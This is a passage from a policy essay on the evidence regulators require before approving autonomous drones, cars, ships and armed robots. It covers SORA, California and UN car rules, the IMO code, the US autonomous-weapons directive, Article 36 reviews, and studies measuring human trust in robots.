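The company could do better still by routing the flight over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre, where it would be at level II even without a parachute. But if the power line ended in a town, the air risk would rise to *c*, and no parachute could bring the flight below level IV.

SORA's calculations assume that an operator loses control no more than about once in 1,000 flight hours at level III and once in 10,000 at level IV. Demonstrating those rates with 95% confidence from flight hours alone would take about 3,000 and 30,000 hours, respectively, without a loss of control. Most applicants will not have flown that much, so the authority relies on good design, maintenance and training to achieve a rate that nobody has measured.

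For air risk *b*, the company also needs a way to detect about half of the aircraft that come near the drone, and for *c* about 90%. Detecting half is tolerable only because so few aircraft fly that low over farmland, so an error in the air risk class would also make the detection requirement wrong.

The remote crew must be able to see where the drone is, notice if it strays and start the emergency procedure, which may mean ending the flight. The application has to explain what happens when the link fails. The power-line drone might wait 20 seconds for the link to return, fly back along the same route and land at a chosen spot. The company should also keep a buffer beside the route, normally at least as wide as the drone's flying height, which here is 100 metres. At medium assurance, the company has to prove its emergency procedures in flight tests or a simulation that it has shown to be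 valid for that purpose.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves driverless cars in stages. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, before it can apply to deploy the cars. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), adds that the rules require a more rigorous safety case from every manufacturer. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements set by the state's utilities commission.

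Fifty thousand miles is far too short to establish a car's injury rate. At the human injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still have about a 68% chance of finishing a phase without injuring anyone. Over 500,000 miles, the chance would be about 2%. The shorter distance can reveal faults that occur every few hundred miles and give the DMV a record of how the company deals with them, but the safety case has to provide the rest of the evidence.

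California distinguishes remote drivers, who control the vehicle, from remote assistants, who give it information or advice. Only remote drivers need a dedicated permit, but assistants must hold a valid driving licence, as the law firm Sidley explains in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds, according to Automotive Fleet. France requires remote operators to have an authorisation and a licence for the category of vehicle, and requires a separate supervisor to check that they follow the procedures, according to the transport directorate DGITM (2024).

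None of these people can help if the link fails. The car is usually required to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", generally a safe stop. This is easy in a car park, but a car stopped on a fast road or in front of a fire station is itself a hazard. If the mobile network fails across a city, hundreds of cars may stop at once. Testers therefore need to cut the link at awkward places and moments, and to test many cars together. Simulation suits fleet-wide failures because the question is mostly where the cars would stop.

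### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first worldwide rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The rules come in two texts with much the same technical content. One is a regulation for places such as the EU and Japan, where a government body must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The other is a global technical regulation for a wider group that includes the United States and China, where each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

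The binding text of the UN's new rules for driverless vehicles is not yet in force, though UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the text, which will take effect as Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States has no federal safety rule of this kind. Its road safety regulator is updating voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *US Activity on Update to the Automated Driving System Guidance*.

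The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither text sets a single crash rate for this. An official who helped draft them told the forum that they rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The evidence comes from five sources, which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls pillars. For example, a manufacturer can simulate a child running out from behind a parked van thousands of times, varying the child's speed, the width of the gap and the light. On a test track, it can send a dummy out in front of a real car to check the brakes and sensors. Trials on public roads show how the car behaves around real children and vans, even if no child runs out. An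 audit examines the company, including whether its engineers would have thought of this scenario and whether their simulator is credible. Once the car is in service, monitoring picks up near misses that the earlier work did not predict.

Simulation can therefore supply much of the evidence, but the manufacturer has to show that it is credible. According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors must judge whether simulation, track and road results together cover enough situations to support the safety case. The regulation still requires road trials, and only these can reveal situations that nobody has listed as scenarios. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, therefore goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence.

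The approval authority, or an assessor working for it, can run confirmatory tests. The European Commission proposed guidance under which the assessor would choose scenarios with the safety case in mind, including some outside the conditions the car was designed for. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that these tests may also take place in simulation. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the tests may repeat the manufacturer's mistakes.

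The texts are weaker on remote help. The regulation uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The same document describes a proposal to distinguish monitoring, assistance and intervention in a later version of the regulation. The distinction affects what to test, because a person who only monitors the car needs a reliable picture of it, while someone who steers it also needs a link with little delay. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 7 metres during a half-second delay.

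### Ships and the rules of seamanship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is moving more slowly. Under its safety committee's 2025 timetable, a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships was due in May 2026, and a binding one would follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. Until then, a country that registers an autonomous ship has to decide for itself whether the ship is as safe as the existing conventions require, often relying on a classification society such as Lloyd's Register.

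The draft code sets goals and leaves the owner to show how a ship meets them. The owner describes the planned operations, defines the conditions the automatic systems can handle, and assesses the risks. A human master remains responsible for every ship and may be ashore, but must be able to intervene. If the ship can no longer work within its defined conditions, for example because the link has failed, it must enter a planned fallback state, such as slowing down, holding its position, anchoring or continuing to a quieter area. None of these is safe everywhere, since a ship that stops in a busy traffic lane may cause a collision.

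This code is for cargo ships, so it would not cover the search robot from the earlier examples. National rules cover small craft instead. Britain's workboat code, for instance, has included requirements for remotely operated vessels under 24 metres since 2023.

Every ship must also follow the international collision regulations of 1972, which are hard to turn into tests. Some parts are precise. For example, a vessel is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side). But under Rule 8, a ship must act in ample time and with "due regard to the observance of good seamanship", and any change of course should be large enough for the other ship to notice readily.

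Suppose an autonomous ship and a ferry meet head-on, each travelling at 12 knots, and the ferry holds its course. If the autonomous ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at a range of 3 nautical miles, they will pass about 0.78 miles apart. A turn of only 10 degrees at 9 miles would give the same passing distance. A test that measures only the closest approach would score the two manoeuvres equally, but the ferry's officer might not notice the smaller turn and might turn the wrong way.

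Testers could never finish listing the exceptions to a rule that the ship must turn by at least 30 degrees. The turn would be a mistake if a fishing boat lay to starboard, where slowing down might be better, and testers would also need exceptions for shallow water, tugs with a tow and yachts that behave oddly. Even a ship that obeyed every numbered instruction about turning could break Rule 2, which holds it responsible for neglecting any precaution that seamen would ordinarily take. Rule 2 also allows a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger.

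Timing a manoeuvre to avoid a collision is just as difficult. In a crossing, the ship with the right of way must at first keep its course and speed, but it must act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. Testers can calculate that moment in a simulator because they know the other ship's turning circle. At sea, the autonomous ship has to judge that moment from the other ship's size and behaviour, as an officer would.

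A workable test would combine fixed limits with human judgement. A collision, or a turn towards the other ship without good reason, would be an automatic failure. Experienced masters would then mark recordings of the remaining encounters, without knowing whether a crew or a computer was in charge. Testers should report any disagreement between the masters rather than average their marks. The computer would pass if its marks were close to those of competent crews over several hundred varied encounters. Simulators suit this work because testers cannot stage hundreds of near-collisions with real tankers. The Norwegian classification society DNV already includes simulator tests in its guidance on autonomous ships. Sea trials would still have to show that the ship detects small boats in rain and swell.

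### Permission in steps

None of these authorities gives a new kind of robot full freedom at once:

| Field | Narrow permission | Wider permission | Widest permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drones | Waivers for particular flights | Proposed permits with limits on fleet size | Proposed certificates |
| EU drones | Flights over few people, largely on declarations | Flights over more people, with test evidence | Certification, much as for crewed aircraft |
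| Californian cars | Testing with a safety driver | Testing with nobody at the wheel | Public deployment |
| EU cars | Up to 1,500 of each type a year | Valet parking in unlimited numbers | Other uses in unlimited numbers |
| Ships | A crew aboard that can take over | A smaller crew, with help from shore | No crew, with the master ashore |

The EU's rules on valet parking, in which a car parks itself, show how an authority can widen permission where the danger is lowest. The EU had allowed small numbers of driverless vehicles since 2022. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission judged that it could lift the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for valet parking first. The regulation caps the speed at 30 kilometres per hour and lists scenarios to test, such as an object behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The FAA is also extending its trials. *How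 New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the second phase of the agency's BEYOND programme will study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

Success at one step supports the next only if it tests what is about to change. A car's 50,000 miles with a safety driver support the next phase mainly by showing what the car would have done without that driver. A hundred voyages with a crew aboard show little about how an empty ship would handle an engine-room fire. At each step, an authority should therefore ask which safeguard the next step removes and what evidence there is that the robot can manage without it. An authority can also reverse a step. Walford (2026) reports in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars drove into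 a construction closure.

### The maker's own evidence

Critics of these systems object that the company seeking approval also produces most of the evidence. The Boeing 737 MAX is a strong example. After two crashes killed 346 people, a US House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing.

The EU's valet parking rules have a smaller version of the problem. In several of the tests, the car has to stop for the "smallest relevant object", which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies what that is, so a system that can't detect toddlers could in principle be tested with a dummy the size of a ten-year-old. The approval authority can prevent this if its officials notice, because it sets the pass criteria and may require more scenarios.

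Regulators reply that only the manufacturer could produce the evidence. It has the software, the logs and the simulator, and an authority that ran every test would need as many staff as the company. This is a fair reason to let companies run the tests, but not to let them choose all of them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance for the UN regulation. Under that guidance, an assessor could identify situations missing from a manufacturer's tests and request evidence about them. This would answer much of the objection if the assessor had enough expertise and time to find the gaps.

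### The cost of delay

Other critics think that authorities already ask for too much. They argue that if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, more people will die with every year of delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared policies in a 2017 model and found that introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

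Some of the delay has little to do with evidence. Congress first told the FAA to integrate drones into American airspace in 2012, and the agency then missed its 2024 deadline for proposing Part 108 by about 11 months. In California, heavy driverless trucks were not eligible for a permit until this year, though companies were running them in Texas. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. The required mileage is a much smaller obstacle, since twenty trucks that each cover 500 miles a day would complete 500,000 miles in 50 days.

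The argument from lives saved depends on evidence that the machine is safer. It is strong for a car with a long record on similar streets but weak for a new ship with no record. It also depends on what the robot replaces. A drone that inspects a power line may spare a helicopter crew a dangerous low flight, while a drone that delivers coffee may replace a short walk. Staged permission is a reasonable answer to both kinds of critic, because it lets some machines into service early while limiting the harm if they prove worse than expected. But it works only if authorities act promptly when the evidence arrives.

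### Where ethics comes in

These rules mostly concern whether a robot is safe and obeys the law. They also settle some ethical questions, though these are usually not labelled as ethical. SORA, for example, allows a drone over nearly empty land to be much less reliable than one over villages. Without a parachute, the power-line drone would be at level II on the empty route and level IV on the original one, so SORA would tolerate a loss of control about 100 times as often on the empty route. The expected number of people hurt is similar because about 100 times fewer people are below. But a farmer who lives under the empty route faces a far greater personal risk than a villager under the original one, and nobody has to ask whether the farmer agreed to it.

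Part 108's rule on giving way involves a similar choice between the interests of older aircraft's owners and those of delivery companies. The UN standard compares a self-driving car with a careful human driver but doesn't specify how the car should divide risk between its passengers and a cyclist, so a manufacturer could meet the standard while making cyclists worse off.

Maritime law comes closer to testing ethical conduct because it requires a master to help people in distress at sea. The draft IMO code has a chapter on search and rescue. A ship with nobody aboard cannot lift an exhausted swimmer over the side, but it could report the position, stay nearby, shelter a raft from the wind or lower equipment that survivors can use themselves. Testers can check each of these actions with the link to the operator switched off, and an authority could refuse to approve a ship that sails past.

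## What must be shown before an armed robot may act out of contact?

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio links that remotely controlled weapons need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. No treaty in force deals specifically with them, but the general laws of war still apply, so attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and keep any expected harm to civilians proportionate. Whoever sends an armed robot out of contact therefore needs evidence that it will follow these rules when nobody can call it back.

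### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover the search robot.

Suppose a navy sends out a robot boat armed with missiles, with orders to attack enemy minelayers of a certain class within a square of sea 20 kilometres across and a period of twelve hours. The enemy is jamming its radio. Under the directive, the boat is an autonomous weapon because a class of vessel does not count as a specific target. If an officer had chosen a particular flotilla before launch, the same boat would be "semi-autonomous" and face fewer checks.

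The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Trials therefore need people to play the minelayers' crews and try to fool the robot, because target boats that behave as expected would not meet this requirement.

The boat must also complete each attack within the time and area that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. When the boat is out of contact, it can only end the attack, so testers need to check that it can do so at difficult moments, such as between its first and second missiles. If a missile in flight cannot turn away or destroy itself, the boat must stop firing before its twelve hours are up.

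The limit on area is hard to keep. If jamming also blocks satellite navigation, the boat's estimate of its position might be wrong by 2 kilometres. A minelayer travelling at 30 knots covers another 0.9 kilometres during a missile's one-minute flight. To be sure of hitting nothing outside the square, the boat must ignore targets within 2.9 kilometres of the edge, which leaves it about half the area. Field trials would have to establish both distances under jamming.

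Under the directive, once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, engineers must test any later change to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. A change in how the weapon moves between operating states may require new tests of the whole system. This trigger suits a robot with fixed branches, like the 15 transitions of the search mission. It works less well for learned software, because retraining the boat's image classifier could change which vessels it identifies as minelayers without changing any transition. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but the directive does not specify how much testing is enough.

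It also contains no pass marks. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, so a boat that never fired would not qualify. An attack counts as unintended if it uses force against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, or if it causes unacceptable harm to bystanders. Testers therefore need the commander's intentions in writing before they can score a trial.

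The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that nobody has made clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The American government said in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the right level differs between weapons and situations. Both are right, so each programme has to supply its own definition for testing. For the robot boat, the definition could be that an officer chooses the class of target, the area and the hours, and approves a limit on nearby civilian traffic. Testers can then check whether those choices control what the boat attacks.

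### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. The officials examine the design and test plans at the first review and look for results at the second, including evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithm, mission, environment, targets or the expected enemy response changes substantially.

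Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, and two of them could work out of contact:

| Exempt weapon | Example | Could it work without a link? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on a chosen ship | Yes |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels from sudden or massed attacks, by firing at objects | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | No |
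| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, by firing at objects | A gun on a robot boat that shoots down drones | No |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A radio jammer | Yes |

"Supervised" means that an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A navy that planned to use the drone-shooting gun without a link would therefore need the senior review. The directive is less clear about a gun that loses its link by accident during a fight. The gun's designers could resolve this by making it cease fire when the link is lost, and testers should cut the link to see whether it does.

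In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the duties to test the weapon and check that it is lawful, which the directive sets out elsewhere. But the same urgency may in practice cut the tests short, and the three senior officials who would otherwise review the evidence would not have to check it.

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, now requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The robot boat could have finished its twelve-hour mission four weeks before the committees heard about the waiver. The section covers only waivers, so officials who decide that a weapon is exempt must record the decision under the directive but need not report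 it under this section. A separate annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, due until 2029, must now include legal reviews and may fill part of the gap.

Outsiders know little about how strict the senior review is. The Pentagon indicated in an earlier statement, quoted by Breaking Defense, that no weapon had ever been required to go through it, either because none had qualified or because officials had waived it. Later statements were more ambiguous. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon over several months how it was conducting the reviews, and the Pentagon stayed quiet.

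### The missing revision

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. No updated text appears to be public as of 5 December 2026, so people outside the government can judge the testing requirements only by the 2023 text. The Pentagon could have issued an update without publishing it, although the law would then require it to inform the defence committees within 30 days.

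The memorandum requires that all artificial intelligence adopted for national security be designed to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. Under a strict reading, a robot boat without a communications link fails this requirement, because no person can monitor or correct it. The update could allow onboard software to monitor the limits and stop the attack, or it could require a human on a working link. This choice would matter more to testers than most others, because requiring a link would leave them no out-of-contact attacks to test. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due for White House review by early October.

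The 2023 directive requires tests of whether the AI is robust, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. Some of the public debate is about definitions instead. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right. Testers would then have to examine a targeting program ashore as closely as the boat that fires the missile. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for a more modest update.

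Congress may write some of the rules itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would turn the existing review into law and set up a register of failures and near misses. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Congress had not enacted either by early December. The supervision requirement raises the same question as the memorandum, because a supervisor who cannot reach the boat cannot intervene and can only read its logs later.

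### Who is left to check

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses such tests for the Pentagon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that much of its work duplicated work done by others. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against a resourceful enemy.

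The cuts leave fewer people with no stake in a weapon to question how it was tested, for example why every fishing boat in the trials had its radar reflector up. The number of trials may not fall, because the armed services run most of them. Losing independent reviewers is still serious, because the directive doesn't set pass marks and someone has to argue for them case by case.

The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously in service, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The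 sample covers only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, but the officials were describing projects they worked on.

Meanwhile, the pressure to field such weapons is growing. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to combine the military's drone operations. A memo of 30 November sets targets of a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027 and a commander nominated by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new command, though according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if it doesn't pass a law. None of the target dates Vincent reports are for testing. A single command could still improve testing by paying for shared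 ranges and hired opponents that no small programme could afford, but it could also end up buying, promoting and judging the same robots.

### What a legal review can settle

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to review every new weapon and determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies an autonomous weapon, with a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

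When lawyers review a rifle, they ask whether it can be aimed and whether its bullets cause needless suffering. The soldier decides whether the person in the sights is a lawful target. An autonomous weapon makes part of the soldier's decision, so the lawyers also need evidence of how well it does so, which depends on where it is used.

Suppose trials show that the robot boat recognises 98% of minelayers and mistakes 1% of fishing boats for minelayers. In waters with ten minelayers and ten fishing boats, it would on average attack 9.8 minelayers and 0.1 fishing boats, so about one attack in 100 would be on a fishing boat. In a strait with two minelayers and 400 fishing boats, the same robot, with the same test scores, would attack about two minelayers and four fishing boats, so about two attacks in three would be on fishing boats.

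The lawyers can deal with this by attaching conditions, such as a maximum density of civilian traffic. Somebody must then check the condition before every launch, and the traffic may change during the twelve hours. The review also cannot settle whether a particular attack is proportionate, because that depends on what the attack would gain on the day. The Red Cross's commentary on Article 36 accepts that states need only judge a weapon's expected use, not every possible misuse. But an ordinary use can become unlawful while the robot is out of contact.

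### Britain and the United Nations

Australia's military partners use three different formulas for human involvement, according to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army. Britain's 2022 Ministry of Defence policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement may be live supervision or limits people set beforehand, so the policy does not automatically exclude a robot boat without a communications link. Unlike the United States, Britain has joined Additional Protocol I and is bound by Article 36. Its military lawyers review a weapon at several stages of development, so they can ask for particular trials while engineers can still change the design. "Context-appropriate" leaves testers with much the same problem as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

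States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. About 30 countries have called for a preemptive ban, which the United States does not support, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's group of experts was asked only to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its drafts would prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully and limit the targets, duration and area of operation of other autonomous weapons. Whatever the conference decided, no agreement could take effect by the end of that year, because a new protocol to the convention enters into force only six months after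 twenty states have accepted it.

In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, with three against. The Assembly can start negotiations without consensus, but a treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, and the main developers of these weapons might stay out.

### Certification in place of control

Many campaigners want a rule that a person must keep "meaningful human control" over every attack. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2019 for "meaningful human certification" instead. People make poor decisions about targets when they are tired, hurried or short of information, so a person who approves each shot may add little except the appearance of control. She thought people should use their judgement earlier, by certifying through rigorous tests that a weapon performs better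 than people would.

Arkin makes a similar comparison when he argues that it is wrong not to use a more reliable machine. He points out that a robot need not fire first to save itself and does not act from fear or revenge. He often cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. He has supported a moratorium on such weapons until someone can show that they would kill fewer civilians than people do.

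Sparrow argues that nobody can hold a robot accountable or fairly blame the people around it. The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, and the commander cannot predict or control its choices. He holds that waging war justly requires somebody who can fairly be blamed for each death, so a weapon that leaves no such person should not be used, however accurate it is.

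The International Committee of the Red Cross starts from the fact that somebody who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, time and place, along with human supervision. The American rules already contain some of these limits, but requiring supervision would prevent the robot boat from being used while the enemy is jamming its communications.

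### Telling civilians from fighters

Trials can help Cummings and Arkin most here, because each encounter has a right answer. Testers can put naval crews and the robot through the same encounters and count how often each attacks a fishing boat. Suppose the crews do so in 2% of encounters and the robot's true rate is 1%. If the robot made no mistakes in 149 encounters, testers could rule out the crews' rate with 95% confidence, but this robot would have only a 22% chance of passing that test. If the test instead had 1,000 encounters and allowed up to 12 mistakes, the robot would have about a 79% chance of passing, and a robot no better than the crews would have about a 4% chance. A real comparison would need more encounters, because the crews' own rate is also uncertain.

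Such testing is feasible at sea, at least partly in simulation. It is much harder in a town, where a fighter may wear no uniform and a farmer may carry a rifle. Even the testers may not know who is a lawful target, and a person can stop being one from one minute to the next by surrendering or being wounded.

Good trials also weaken Sparrow's objection. An officer who has seen the results for the strait can foresee that the boat will probably sink several fishing boats. The officer cannot know which ones, but we blame a gunner who fires into a crowded harbour without knowing which shell will fall short. When the error rate is known, we can fairly hold someone responsible for launching the boat. Sparrow could reply that a shell does not select its victim. Many people think that difference matters morally, and trials cannot show whether they are right.

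### Judging proportionality

Proportionality decisions often have no right answer against which testers can count a robot's errors. If six experienced commanders would attack a minelayer moored beside a ferry and four would not, testers cannot score either choice as a mistake. They can check whether the robot follows a table of permitted harm, as Arkin's ethical governor did, but the people who filled in the table have already judged how much harm is acceptable. In such cases, "more reliable than people" means only that the robot is more consistent, which it could be even if its choices were wrong.

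The military advantage of an attack depends on events elsewhere, and while the boat is out of contact it cannot receive news of them, however good its software. At noon, sinking a minelayer might save a convoy due that evening. By six the convoy may have turned back, so the same attack would gain almost nothing and could no longer justify any risk to the ferry. The boat, still jammed, would act on the judgement made at noon. Testers can confirm that it stops after twelve hours, but officers have to decide whether twelve hours is short enough, based on how quickly the campaign is changing.

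The Red Cross's approach is strongest on this point. If the navy confines the boat to an area without civilians, nobody has to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. Testers also have a simpler claim to check: that the boat stays inside the area and recognises when a civilian vessel has entered it. Cummings's certificate could include that restriction and so certify a weapon for a specific place and period, which the Article 36 lawyers also need.

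### Deception and surrender

Once an enemy finds a trick that works, such as the false signals in the hospital-ship scenario, any error rate measured before then may no longer hold. For this reason, the top naval qualification level described earlier requires a human to authorise lethal force, and a robot out of contact cannot get that authorisation. Human crews can be deceived too, so a fair trial would give the same hired opponents equal time to deceive crews and robots. But a jammed robot cannot receive the warnings that crews pass to one another after a trick succeeds.

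Surrender illustrates a limit of trials. The laws of war forbid attacks on people who have clearly surrendered. Suppose the robot boat holds fire when a minelayer stops and shows a white flag. Some crews might then raise the flag, wait for the boat to move on and go back to laying mines. If the navy then sets the boat to ignore white flags, it will kill people who are really surrendering. Testers can measure how often the boat recognises a real surrender and how often it mistakes a false one for real, but not how often the enemy will cheat, because that depends partly on how the navy sets the boat to respond to white flags.

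Arkin's argument helps here, since a robot boat has no crew who could die if it is deceived. A navy could set it to hold fire in every doubtful case and accept that some minelayers will escape. But those minelayers might then mine a channel that crewed ships must use, so holding fire could also lead to deaths, and an officer has to weigh that risk before launch.

Sparrow's objection is hardest to answer when an enemy deceives the robot into killing someone in a way its testers could not reasonably have foreseen. The officer relied on a valid certificate, the testers did competent work, and the enemy bears much of the blame but may never face a court. The American directive still holds commanders and operators responsible for using the weapon with appropriate care. A state can also accept liability in advance and compensate the victims' families, whoever was at fault. The families would then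 have somebody to answer them, though Sparrow would say that a state can pay for a death without being answerable for it.

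## Does test evidence lead people to trust a robot to the right degree?

An officer can have excellent test results for a robot and still trust it too much or too little. The officer may then leave a good robot on deck, send out a bad one, or send a good one into waters it cannot handle. The Monterey group's claim that testing builds trust therefore needs qualifying, because testing should also lower trust in robots that don't deserve it. In experiments, people generally trust robots more when the robots perform well. But people have also followed a robot they had just seen fail, and have changed their opinion of a robot after two demonstrations.

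Soldiers have trusted some robots and distrusted others. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. It also describes SWORD, an armed robot that reached Iraq in 2007 but that soldiers never used in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Their distrust may have been justified, but to find out, somebody would have to compare the soldiers' trust with how often the robot actually failed.

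### Measuring trust

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people, for example, how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, that the robot can do a certain task. de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles. Nine relied on questions the researchers had written for their own study, seven used a validated questionnaire, and ten did not define trust. Results from such studies are hard to compare, since one person may report trusting a robot because it rarely drops things and another because it seems to mean well. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, call these performance-based and relation-based trust.

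A questionnaire at the end of a session cannot show when trust changed. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), Dekarske, Bales and colleagues therefore gave 65 people, with an average age of 19.7, a trust slider that they could move at any time. The participants directed a robot arm that stowed items in a simulated space station. One control program always put the item in the right place, and another got half of them wrong. Afterwards, participants said that the robot's performance had changed their trust, but the timing of their slider movements depended mostly on how far the robot had got with the item and hardly at all on whether it succeeded. An untouched slider is also hard to interpret, because the person may be content or just busy.

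Instead of using questionnaires, researchers can watch what people do, such as whether they take over from the robot or follow its advice. But behaviour doesn't always reflect trust. Hobbs and colleagues note that someone with a very high workload is likely to use an automated assistant even if they distrust it. An officer who trusts a robot may also take over because the rules require it. Questionnaire answers and behaviour can therefore disagree even if both are accurate, so researchers should collect both.

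Nobody can take over from a robot that is out of contact, so it is worth measuring how the officer decides, before launch, whether to send the robot, how near the shipping lane to send it, and for how long.

Any of these measures can show how much people trust a robot without showing whether they are right to. Suppose researchers ask officers whether they would launch two search robots, one sound and one with a faulty sonar:

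| What the officers have seen | Would launch the sound robot | Would launch the faulty robot | Average willingness | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A promotional film | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Full test results | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

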